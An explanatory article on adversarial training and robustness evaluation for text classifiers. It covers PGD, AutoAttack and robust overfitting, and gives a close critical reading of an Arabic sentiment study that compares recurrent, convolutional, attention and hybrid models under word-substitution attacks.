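# Adversarial robustness and model architecture: recurrent, convolutional and attention layers compared under adversarial training

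## The three kinds of layer and how adversarial training works

A classifier is adversarially robust when small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its answer. An attacker might slightly shift the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or replace "films" with "movies" in a review, changes that a person would hardly notice or would consider harmless. Ordinary training gives very little protection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that correctly classified 99.2% of the handwritten digits in a test set, but only 6.4% after a simple attack altered the images.

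The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs that an attack has altered. In the recipe that Mądry and colleagues used for colour photographs, the attack takes seven gradient steps on every image before each weight update, so training needs roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Someone building a spam filter or a review classifier has to choose the model's layers anyway, so it would help to know whether some layers resist attack better than others, after either ordinary or adversarial training. For text, the usual choices are recurrent, convolutional and self-attention layers. Builders also combine them in hybrid models, and one group of researchers trained seven Arabic sentiment classifiers with and without an added convolution to see what effect it had.

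It is easy to argue for or against the robustness of each kind of layer. In favour of robustness, a convolution covers only a few neighbouring words at a time, so one altered word might spoil only a little of its output. A recurrent layer might let the effect of an altered word fade as the sentence goes on, and attention might give the word no weight. Judging these arguments requires knowing what the layers compute.

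### What the layers compute

All three kinds of layer start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model looks up in a table, one list for each word. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) used 300 numbers per word, taken from word2vec, a published table trained on 100 billion words of Google News. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers, even when their meanings differ. In that table, for example, the nearest neighbour of "bad" is "good". After Kim let the embeddings change during training on movie reviews, the nearest neighbour became "terrible".

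A recurrent layer goes through the embeddings in order and carries a state, which is another list of numbers. In the simplest version the new state depends on the current word xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = g(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here W and U are learned matrices and g squashes each number into a fixed range. This simple layer overwrites its whole state at every word. It is hard to train it to retain information for long because the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, tends to shrink toward zero as it passes back through many steps. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) describe the two common fixes in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*. Both use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current word and the previous state.

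The long short-term memory layer, or LSTM, keeps a separate memory c. A forget gate f scales down the old memory, and an input gate i scales the new content c̃ before the layer adds it:

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ

A third gate controls how much of the memory shows in the layer's output. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate memory. It blends the old state with a candidate for the new one, hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compare its update gate z to a mixing valve for hot and cold water. Its reset gate can drop the old state from the calculation of the candidate. On music and speech data, Chung and colleagues found both gated layers better overall than the simple one but could not determine which of the two was better. A bidirectional recurrent layer joins the outputs of two recurrent layers, one running forwards and one backwards.

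A one-dimensional convolutional layer applies one small filter to every short window of words. For a window of three words, the filter multiplies the three embeddings by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) illustrates this with "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", where nine words give seven windows of width 3. Padding the ends with blanks gives one output per word. Kim used 100 filters for each of three widths (3, 4 and 5 words) and kept only each filter's largest value in the sentence, a step called max pooling, which turns a sentence of any length into 300 numbers.

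A self-attention layer lets every position draw on every other. It turns each embedding into three vectors by multiplying it with three learned matrices; the names for the vectors are query, key and value. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key. A function called softmax then converts the scores for position i into positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted average of all the values:

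outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ valueⱼ

The weights in an attention layer depend on the words in the sentence, whereas a convolution uses the same weights for every sentence once training is over. Replacing a word can therefore change both the weight given to that position and what that position contributes. Transformers are networks that stack many attention layers.

### How far one changed word reaches

Suppose a sentence has ten words and an attacker replaces the fourth. A convolution of width 3 with padded ends computes its output at each position from the word there and its two neighbours, so only the outputs at positions 3, 4 and 5 can change. A second convolution of the same width, applied to those outputs, can spread the change to positions 2 to 6. Each further layer can extend it by one position on either side, so the change needs six layers to reach position 10.

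A forward recurrent layer processes words 1 to 3 before word 4, so changing word 4 can affect only the outputs at positions 4 to 10. In a bidirectional layer, the backward half can also change the outputs at positions 4 down to 1, so the two halves together can affect all ten. A single self-attention layer can also affect all ten, because every weighted average includes word 4.

How far a change spreads through a layer is a poor guide to robustness, although it seems to favour convolutions. Every one of these networks ends by combining its positions into a single answer, so changing word 4 can affect the answer in all of them. Robustness then depends on how large the change still is when it reaches that final step, which depends on the learned weights and the rest of the sentence.

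The effect of changing one word can vary widely in all three kinds of layer, as some made-up numbers show. In an LSTM with a forget gate of 0.9 at every word, a disturbance that enters the memory at word 4 shrinks to 0.9⁶, or about 53% of its size, by word 10, ignoring its indirect effects through the gates. With a forget gate of 0.5, only 1.6% is left. In a convolutional layer, suppose a filter has its largest value, 0.9, at position 8. If the new word raises the values at positions 3 to 5 to 0.7, max pooling still picks the 0.9 and the change disappears. If it raises one of them to 1.5, the pooled value becomes 1.5 and the rest of the sentence doesn't affect that filter's output. In self-attention, a word with a weight of 0.02 hardly matters, but the attacker may find a replacement whose key matches the other words' queries so well that its weight rises to 0.8.

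So the same layer can damp a change or amplify it, and training decides which.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as two nested problems. Let θ stand for the model's weights, L for the loss (a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong), and S for the set of alterations the attacker may make. Training then looks for the θ that makes this average as small as possible:

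(1/N) Σᵢ [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that increases the loss most for one training example xᵢ with correct label yᵢ. The minimisation outside is ordinary training on the altered example. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient at the worst alteration gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and nobody finds the exact worst case, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice.

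The set S is the main part of the threat model, which specifies what alterations the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. For images, S is usually defined by a limit on the size of δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, no single number in the image may change by more than ε. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε², so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The two limits are hard to compare directly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 permits changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, while researchers often use an ℓ2 limit of about 0.5 for the same images.

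Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual way to look for the inner maximum. (It climbs the loss; the name comes from descending on its negative.) Under an ℓ∞ limit it goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the limit, so that every number in the image has moved by some amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each number in the image it tells whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
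3. Move every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever the total change has gone past ε, cut it back to ε. Also keep each pixel within the range of valid brightness.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

On photographs with brightness from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps. A pixel that starts at 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109. The projection cuts 109 back to 108, and the pixel stays there. For an ℓ2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

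PGD finds only a local maximum. To see how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that a model robust against PGD would be robust against any attack that relies on gradients alone.

They also found that larger networks did better. Very small networks, which could learn to read digits accurately with ordinary training, gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD. Differences in size can therefore distort a comparison of layer types under adversarial training. Chung and colleagues controlled for size in their work on recurrent layers by choosing the number of units so that each network had about the same number of weights. On the music data, this meant 36 units for the LSTM, 46 for the GRU and 100 for the simple layer.

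### Words instead of pixels

None of this applies directly to text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulties. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word like "film" can't be changed by a similarly small amount. A reader also notices a changed word, while a viewer would miss a changed pixel. Researchers have taken two approaches to these difficulties.

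The first is to alter the embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, treated the embeddings of a whole review as one long vector, moved it a distance ε in the direction that lowered the probability of the correct label fastest, and trained an LSTM on the result. They first rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, since the model could otherwise have learned embeddings so large that a change of length ε had almost no effect. A variant that needs no labels reduced the error on unaltered movie reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. But the altered embeddings don't correspond to any words, so an attacker who can only type words could not produce them. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed the method only as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

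The other way is to list which words may replace each word. In Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, every word in a review has a list of permitted substitutes that includes the word itself, and the attacker may choose one from each list. The lists drew on each word's eight nearest neighbours in special embeddings that push opposites apart, because ordinary embeddings would have offered "good" as a substitute for "bad". Jia and colleagues also removed substitutes that made the sentence implausible. An attacker could really make these substitutions, but there is no longer a gradient to follow from one allowed input to the next, and there are too many versions to try them all. A ten-word sentence with nine options per word has about 3.5 billion versions, and the median review in the dataset they used has 10³¹.

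### Four accuracies, and how a weak attack flatters a model

Papers in this field use "robust accuracy" for several different quantities. Four terms keep them apart:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Attacked accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after one particular attack has altered the inputs.
- Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every alteration the threat model allows.
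- Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no allowed alteration changes the correct answer.

Robust accuracy is the one people want, and for large networks it is usually impossible to compute. The others fence it in. A proof covers every alteration, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy, though it may fall far short of it, because a failed proof does not mean that a successful attack exists. An attack tries only some of the allowed alterations, so attacked accuracy cannot be lower than robust accuracy, as long as the attack stays within the limits. And since leaving the input alone is also allowed, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. In short:

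certified ≤ robust ≤ attacked, and robust ≤ clean

Accuracy under attack is also usually lower than clean accuracy, but this isn't guaranteed. If the attack also alters inputs the model had misclassified, the model may then classify some of them correctly.

Attacked accuracy overstates robust accuracy by an amount that depends on the attack. A photograph classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its attacked accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

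PGD can fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which the evaluator may choose badly. The other is the usual loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of this loss is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers, so the model looks robust without being any harder to fool. A recurrent network whose gradients fade over a long text might also look more robust than it is, because a gradient attack could struggle with the early words while a simple search through substitutes succeeds.

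AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's output scores. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the output scores, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

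Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. In 48 cases accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 of those it was lower by more than ten points. One defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 89.5% of the images correctly against PGD with the usual loss and none against PGD with the other loss. Models from plain adversarial training lost much less accuracy; the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness for image models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that used it to score more than 120 defences. AutoAttack works with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits on continuous inputs, so it does not apply to lists of substitute words.

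For one digit classifier in the same evaluation, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy were close. Its clean accuracy was 98.38%. The paper that introduced it reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. A proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points, or about 64 of the 10,000 test images. Most models have no useful proof, so their accuracy under attack gives only an upper bound.

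### Robust overfitting

The score also depends on when training stops. Ordinary deep learning models are commonly trained for as long as possible, because results on test data rarely get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can make them worse. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned cut in the size of the training steps, and then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the model kept improving on attacked training images. They called this robust overfitting. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy on attacked test images fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

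Saving the model when its robustness peaks avoids most of the damage. When Rice and colleagues did this with plain PGD training, it matched a newer method that had seemed a clear advance. They chose the peak using the test images, which slightly inflates the result; using a separate validation set avoids this. Clean accuracy doesn't help find the peak. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked the test images that lost their robustness between the peak and the end of training, and found that the model still classified them correctly without an attack.

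There is no agreed explanation. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that models first learn features which several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, then drop them late in training, when relying on them makes it harder to reduce the training loss further. They also confirmed that the effect grows with the size of the permitted change, from mild at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 to severe at 8/255.

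Robust overfitting does not always occur. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), when the training data included an extra 20 million artificially generated images, the model was best at the end of training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust overfitting disappeared when the attacker maximised the margin between a wrong class and the right one instead of the training loss. For attention, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) shows theoretically that a two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data perfectly and still do well on attacked test data if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and to the change the attacker is allowed to make.

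Many older comparisons of architectures trained every model for the same number of passes through the data. If a recurrent model's robustness peaks at pass 10 and a convolutional model's at pass 30, stopping both at pass 30 will make the convolutional model look more robust even if both reached the same peak.

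## Seven Arabic sentiment classifiers with and without an added convolution

Radman and Duwairi (2024), in *Towards a robust deep learning framework for Arabic sentiment analysis*, trained seven small classifiers to tell favourable Arabic book reviews from unfavourable ones, attacked them by replacing words with near-synonyms, and then trained them again against the same attack. They saved each model at its own best point instead of stopping all of them together. Three of the seven are versions of another three with a convolutional layer added in front, so comparing each pair shows how that layer changed clean and attacked scores, at least for this dataset and this attack.

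People usually combine convolutional and LSTM layers because their strengths seem to complement each other. In *A Combined CNN and LSTM Model for Arabic Sentiment Analysis*, Alayba, Palade and colleagues (2018) describe convolutional networks as good at selecting features and LSTMs as good at learning from sequences. Radman and Duwairi review another comparison, in which a hybrid of the two did better than the other models on two sets of Arabic posts. Those results are for ordinary text, and a layer that improves performance on ordinary text may still make a model easier to fool.

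### The reviews and the models

The reviews come from LABR, a collection of more than 63,000 Arabic book reviews rated from one to five. Radman and Duwairi used a balanced selection of 16,448. They counted ratings of four and five as positive and one and two as negative, and left out the neutral threes. They then removed reviews longer than 128 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which left 9,981 for training, 1,462 for validation and 2,902 for testing.

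The word embeddings came from the Twitter-trained version of AraVec, a published table with 300 numbers per word. To match more words to the table, Radman and Duwairi removed diacritics and non-Arabic characters and merged variant forms of the same letter. They kept the embeddings fixed during training so that the distances between words would keep their original meaning, because the attack looks up each word's neighbours in the table.

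All seven models end in the same way. They take both the average and the maximum of each feature over the whole review, pass the results through a layer of 64 units and output a probability for each of the two classes. They differ in what comes between the embeddings and this ending:

- The LSTM and GRU models have two bidirectional recurrent layers, with 128 and 64 units.
- The CNN model has two convolutional layers, each with 128 filters of width 3.
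- The MHA model has two layers of multi-head attention, which runs several self-attention calculations side by side, here eight, and combines their outputs. It also adds a code for each word's position, because attention alone takes no account of word order.
- The LSTM-CNN, GRU-CNN and MHA-CNN models have one convolutional layer with 128 filters of width 3 between the embeddings and the layers just described. Despite the order of the names, the convolution comes first.

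The attention models contain no recurrent layer. They allow a comparison of attention with recurrence, but none of the seven is a recurrent model with attention added.

Adding the convolution also shrinks the LSTM layer after it, because the input at each position drops from 300 numbers to 128, one from each filter. Based on the published layer sizes, and assuming that 128 and 64 are the units in each direction, the LSTM model has about 620,000 trainable weights and the LSTM-CNN model has about 560,000, despite its extra layer. Any difference between their scores could come from mixing neighbouring words or from reducing 300 numbers to 128.

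Every model trained for ten passes through the data in batches of 256 reviews, with 39 batches per pass and 390 in all. This is a shorter training run than in the image experiments.

### The attack

Before attacking anything, Radman and Duwairi listed ten neighbours for every word in AraVec. They chose the words with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack on a review then has four steps:

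1. Run the model on the review and compute the loss against the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embeddings x.
3. Scale the gradient to the same ℓ2 length as the embeddings and add it, which gives x′ = x + ‖x‖ g/‖g‖.
4. Replace each word with whichever of its ten neighbours has the highest cosine similarity to the shifted embedding in x′.

In a made-up example of the last two steps, a review has one word and each embedding has two numbers. The word's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the gradient scaled to that length is (3, −4), so the shifted embedding is (6, 0). Three of the neighbours are (4, 3), (2, 5) and (5, 2). Their similarities to (6, 0) are 0.80, 0.37 and 0.93, so the attack substitutes (5, 2), although it is the least similar of the three to the original word. In general, when the step is as long as the embedding, the attack picks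 the neighbour whose similarities to the original word and to the gradient have the largest sum.

Radman and Duwairi describe their attack as based on PGD, but it takes a single step from the original embeddings, without a random start, which makes it closer to FGSM. It also doesn't check whether the substitutes raise the loss. A search that tried several neighbours for each word and kept the most damaging would probably cause more errors, so the scores under attack likely overstate how well the models would resist a stronger attack.

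The list of neighbours leaves out the word itself, so the attack as described replaces every word in the review, whereas the attacker in the work of Jia and colleagues could leave any word unchanged. (In the published examples, "Beautiful book" became "Interesting book". The second word looks unchanged in English, perhaps because the substitute was another form of the same Arabic word.) Because every window of three words contains three altered words, the experiment cannot test whether a convolution confines the damage from one altered word to a few positions.

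Some substitutes may also change a review's meaning. Radman and Duwairi chose them from each word's neighbours in ordinary embeddings, and do not describe filtering out opposites or having human readers check the results. In one of their examples, the one-word review "Conventional" becomes "Outdated", which is arguably harsher. A different prediction may be correct after such a substitution.

### Training against the attack

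Radman and Duwairi first trained each model in the ordinary way and attacked it. They then trained new versions under three regimes, recomputing the attack for every batch with the model's current weights:

- Attacked reviews only: the model learns from the attacked versions and never sees a clean review.
- Weight perturbation: the model again learns only from attacked reviews, but the training procedure also disturbs the model's weights before each update.
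- Mixed training: after each update of the weight perturbation kind, the model makes another update on the clean versions of the same reviews.

Adversarial weight perturbation comes from image classification. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) studied the gap between accuracy on attacked training images and accuracy on attacked test images. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, one of their networks correctly classified 84% of the attacked training images but only 43% of the attacked test images. They noticed that the gap grew as the loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights, and that several methods known to improve robustness also reduced this sensitivity, so they trained networks directly to reduce it.

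Let ρ(w) be the average worst-case loss that ordinary adversarial training minimises, for a model with weights w. Wu and colleagues add a disturbance v to the weights and look for the w that makes the following as small as possible:

the maximum over v of ρ(w + v), where ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l

The limit γ is relative to the size of each layer's weights. A fixed limit would make little sense, because in many networks multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any output.

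For each batch, the procedure first attacks the inputs as usual. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss on the whole attacked batch, computes the training gradient at this worse point, takes the training step, and finally subtracts the disturbance:

w ← (w + v) − η∇ρ(w + v) − v

Here η is the size of the training step. The two v's cancel, so the original weights move by a gradient computed at the disturbed weights. The loss can stay low only if nearby weights would also do well.

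On CIFAR-10 this raised the best attacked accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4%, and attacked accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%, with about 8% more computing time. The much larger gain at the end of training suggests that the method works mostly by preventing robust overfitting. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* after varying the size of the disturbance. Small disturbances improved the best attacked accuracy somewhat, while large ones reduced it. The researchers attributed the reduction to the network using its capacity to resist changes to its weights. They also found that disturbing the weights only for examples with a small loss was enough to stop the overfitting.

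Wu and colleagues saw clear improvements when the size of the disturbance, γ, was between 0.001 and 0.005, but at 0.02 accuracy under attack fell on both training and test images. In the Arabic experiment, the algorithm that Radman and Duwairi printed scales the disturbance to the full length of each layer's weights, which amounts to γ = 1, at least 200 times the useful size. A disturbance that large in a harmful direction should ruin a model, but theirs trained well, so their code may have included a smaller factor that they did not print.

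### Choosing which version to keep

After ordinary training, Radman and Duwairi kept the version of each model with the best clean score on the validation reviews. For adversarial training they devised a checkpoint score that combines clean and attacked results:

checkpoint score = (a × clean F1 + b × attacked F1) / (a + b)

Radman and Duwairi set a:b to 1:2 for training on attacked reviews only and for weight perturbation, and to 2:1 for mixed training. In the regimes without clean reviews, models gradually lost accuracy on clean text. They also tried 2:1 there, which slightly improved the clean score but held back the attacked score. In mixed training, the attacked score rose early and the clean score lagged, so they gave clean reviews more weight to bring the two scores closer.

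They report only one checkpoint score, and it does not fit the stated weights. The GRU trained only on attacked reviews has a checkpoint score of 0.780, with validation scores of 0.732 on clean reviews and 0.875 on attacked ones. Weighting clean and attacked reviews 1:2, as stated, would give 0.827, while 2:1 gives 0.780. They may have reversed the weights for training on attacked reviews only, which would have favoured versions that did better on clean text.

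The saved best versions of the models had received different amounts of training. With attacked reviews only, the LSTM's checkpoint score never improved after the first pass, so its published results come from a model trained on each review only once. The other six kept improving until at least the third pass. With weight perturbation, every model needed at least five passes, and the MHA model was still improving at the tenth.

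### The results

The scores below are weighted F1 on the test set, multiplied by 100, with the clean score before the slash and the attacked score after it. F1 for one class is TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)), where TP is the number of reviews the model correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it wrongly puts in the other class. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of the two classes according to their size. Because the classes are so well balanced, it never differs from accuracy by more than 0.3 points, so the scores can be read as clean and attacked accuracy.

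| Model | Ordinary training | Attacked reviews only | Weight perturbation | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.4 / 57.6 | 70.6 / 83.6 | 73.2 / 88.6 | 81.6 / 84.7 |
| GRU | 81.9 / 60.6 | 74.5 / 86.7 | 70.1 / 86.8 | 81.7 / 84.9 |
| CNN | 78.8 / 59.6 | 73.7 / 77.4 | 74.9 / 77.0 | 79.4 / 78.6 |
| MHA | 77.7 / 66.2 | 72.5 / 75.5 | 71.7 / 73.8 | 77.6 / 77.0 |
| LSTM-CNN | 81.9 / 47.4 | 74.9 / 79.6 | 76.0 / 80.1 | 82.0 / 80.5 |
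| GRU-CNN | 80.9 / 54.6 | 75.9 / 79.3 | 75.7 / 79.7 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
| MHA-CNN | 79.0 / 57.4 | 73.7 / 77.1 | 73.2 / 75.2 | 77.1 / 79.7 |

After ordinary training, the attack lowered the LSTM's score by 24.8 points and the MHA model's by only 11.5. The MHA model had the lowest clean score of the seven but the highest attacked score. After adversarial training, it had the lowest attacked score under all three regimes. Choosing attention for its robustness after ordinary training would therefore have led to the weakest model after adversarial training, at least as measured by this attack.

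Training on attacked reviews alone lowered scores on clean text by 11.8 points for the LSTM and 5.1 for the CNN. Mixed training removed nearly all of this loss, with clean scores within one point of ordinary training for six of the seven models, and attacked scores between 77.0 and 84.9. Mixed training is therefore the most useful of the three regimes, although many of the adversarially trained models score higher on attacked reviews than on clean ones, which casts doubt on what the attack measures.

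Averaged over all seven models, weight perturbation changed F1 by −0.1 points on clean reviews and +0.3 on attacked ones, compared with training on attacked reviews only. Radman and Duwairi also credit it with improving the models overall, but their example is the LSTM, which gained far more than the average, 2.6 points on clean reviews and 5.0 on attacked ones. The GRU lost 4.4 points on clean reviews and gained 0.1 on attacked ones, and both attention models lost on both measures. The LSTM's large gain may be partly due to extra training, since its saved version without weight perturbation came from the first pass.

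It is also unclear whether weight perturbation contributed anything to mixed training, because the experiment did not include training on clean and attacked reviews together without it. Mixed training also updates the model's weights twice per batch instead of once, and Radman and Duwairi selected its checkpoints using a score that was weighted differently. The perturbation, the extra update and the checkpoint selection could each account for part of the improvement on clean text.

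Radman and Duwairi describe their results as better than those in other languages, such as those of Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, where accuracy under attack did not exceed 57.60%. But the two studies used different data, and Radman and Duwairi tested their models with the same single-step attack they had used in training, so their higher accuracy does not show that the Arabic models are more robust.

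### How the convolution changed the scores

Subtracting each plain model's scores from those of its hybrid gives the change that came with the convolution, in points, again with clean before attacked:

| Convolution added to | Ordinary training | Attacked reviews only | Weight perturbation | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.5 / −10.2 | +4.3 / −4.0 | +2.8 / −8.5 | +0.4 / −4.2 |
| GRU | −1.0 / −6.0 | +1.4 / −7.4 | +5.6 / −7.1 | −0.9 / −4.1 |
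| MHA | +1.3 / −8.8 | +1.2 / +1.6 | +1.5 / +1.4 | −0.5 / +2.7 |

Adding a convolution lowered the attacked scores of the two recurrent models in every comparison, by 4.0 to 10.2 points. On a test set of 2,902 reviews, 10.2 points is about 296 reviews. With ordinary training, the LSTM-CNN scored 47.4 under attack, slightly worse than a coin toss. The clean scores alone would not have revealed this drop, since the LSTM scored 82.4 and the LSTM-CNN 81.9, a difference of about 15 reviews that could easily be sampling error.

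When the models trained only on attacked reviews, adding a convolution raised the LSTM's accuracy on clean reviews by 4.3 points and lowered it on attacked ones by 4.0, so the average of the two hardly changed. The plain LSTM had made only one pass through the data in this comparison, so part of the 4.3-point gain may reflect too little training. With mixed training, the convolution lowered both recurrent models' accuracy on attacked reviews by about four points and changed their accuracy on clean reviews by less than one.

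Under ordinary training, adding a convolution lowered the multi-head attention (MHA) model's score on attacked reviews by 8.8 points, much as it lowered the recurrent models' scores, but it raised the MHA model's score under all three adversarial regimes. Radman and Duwairi write that the plain models outperformed the ones with a convolution on attacked reviews. That holds for the LSTM and the GRU but not for the MHA model under adversarial training, so the experiment does not support a general rule that adding a convolution harms robustness.

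They also report that, after ordinary training, the convolution helped both the GRU and the MHA model on clean reviews. For the GRU, F1 did rise on the validation reviews, from 81.5 to 81.7, but it fell on the test reviews, from 81.9 to 80.9.

In eight of the nine comparisons after adversarial training, a hybrid's score under attack fell between that of the plain model it extends and that of the CNN, which has only convolutional layers. The exception was the MHA-CNN in mixed training, which scored higher than both. With weight perturbation, for example, the LSTM scored 88.6, the LSTM-CNN 80.1 and the CNN 77.0, while the MHA scored 73.8 and the MHA-CNN 75.2. Adding a convolution therefore seems to have moved each model's score towards the CNN's, lowering it for the recurrent models and raising it for the attention model.

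This account does not hold after ordinary training, where all three combined models were weak but the CNN alone was not particularly so. The CNN scored 59.6 under attack and the LSTM 57.6, but the LSTM-CNN scored 47.4. The GRU-CNN and the MHA-CNN also did worse than both the CNN and their versions without a convolution.

The attack might explain some of this, because it relies on a single gradient. That gradient may give a less useful direction after passing back through recurrent layers alone than after also passing through a convolution. If so, the plain models would look more robust than they are. Attacking all seven models with a search that uses only their outputs would help to settle this, but Radman and Duwairi did not do that.

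### The explanations on offer

Radman and Duwairi suggest that the convolution obscures the words that show whether a reviewer liked the book. A filter turns a window of three words into a single number, which may lose that information in some reviews. They did not test this idea and call for further study.

The blurring explanation fits the results only partly. If the convolution simply lost polarity words, the models should also do worse on clean reviews, but there the recurrent models lost at most a point and in some regimes gained several. The loss would have to matter mainly when words have been replaced, which is possible because a clean review may contain enough strong words to survive some blurring, while an attacked one has only weaker substitutes. But the layer has 128 filters with learned weights, so it could learn to give most of the weight to the middle word in the window. A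 useful test would be a convolution of width 1, which reduces each word's 300 numbers to 128 without mixing neighbouring words. If the score under attack fell just as far, blurring could not be the cause. Another test would be to place the convolution after the recurrent layers, so that it could not blur words before those layers process them.

They also take the plain models' higher scores on attacked text as a sign that these models overfit the kind of text they trained on. If so, the convolution makes a model less specialised, which would explain why adding it to recurrent models trained without clean reviews raised their scores on clean text and lowered their scores on attacked text. But specialisation cannot be the whole explanation, because in mixed training, where the models saw both kinds of text, adding the convolution still lowered the attacked score by about four points with no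 clear gain on clean text.

The paper attributes the weak results of attention to a shortage of data. It cites earlier work in which transformers overfitted small training sets, and expects that more than 9,981 reviews would help. It does not test this either, although training the same models on a quarter, half and all of the reviews would have given some indication. The MHA model was also the most robust of the seven after ordinary training on the same reviews, so a shortage of data would have to explain why it gained so little from adversarial training as well as why it was less accurate.

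*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) used much more data, with 93,000 hotel reviews and 50,000 social media posts. It attacked a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text. The attack ranked the words of a text by deleting each in turn and measuring the change in the model's output. It then replaced the important words with ones proposed by another BERT model, provided that the part of speech matched and the sentence stayed similar in meaning. Four native speakers rated a sample of the altered reviews as close in meaning to the originals, with average scores between 86.5% and 88.5%.

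BERT had the highest clean accuracy, 83% on the hotel reviews and 86% on the posts, against 80% and 83% for the LSTM, as one would expect if attention needs plenty of text to learn from. Alshahrani and colleagues concluded that BERT was also the easiest to fool, but the "accuracy" they relied on is the average of a model's prediction scores, not the share of correct answers. Under attack, this average fell by 14.7 and 26.9 points for BERT and by less than 6 for the other two models. For the convolutional network on hotel reviews, it was 32% before any attack, although the network's clean accuracy was 75%.

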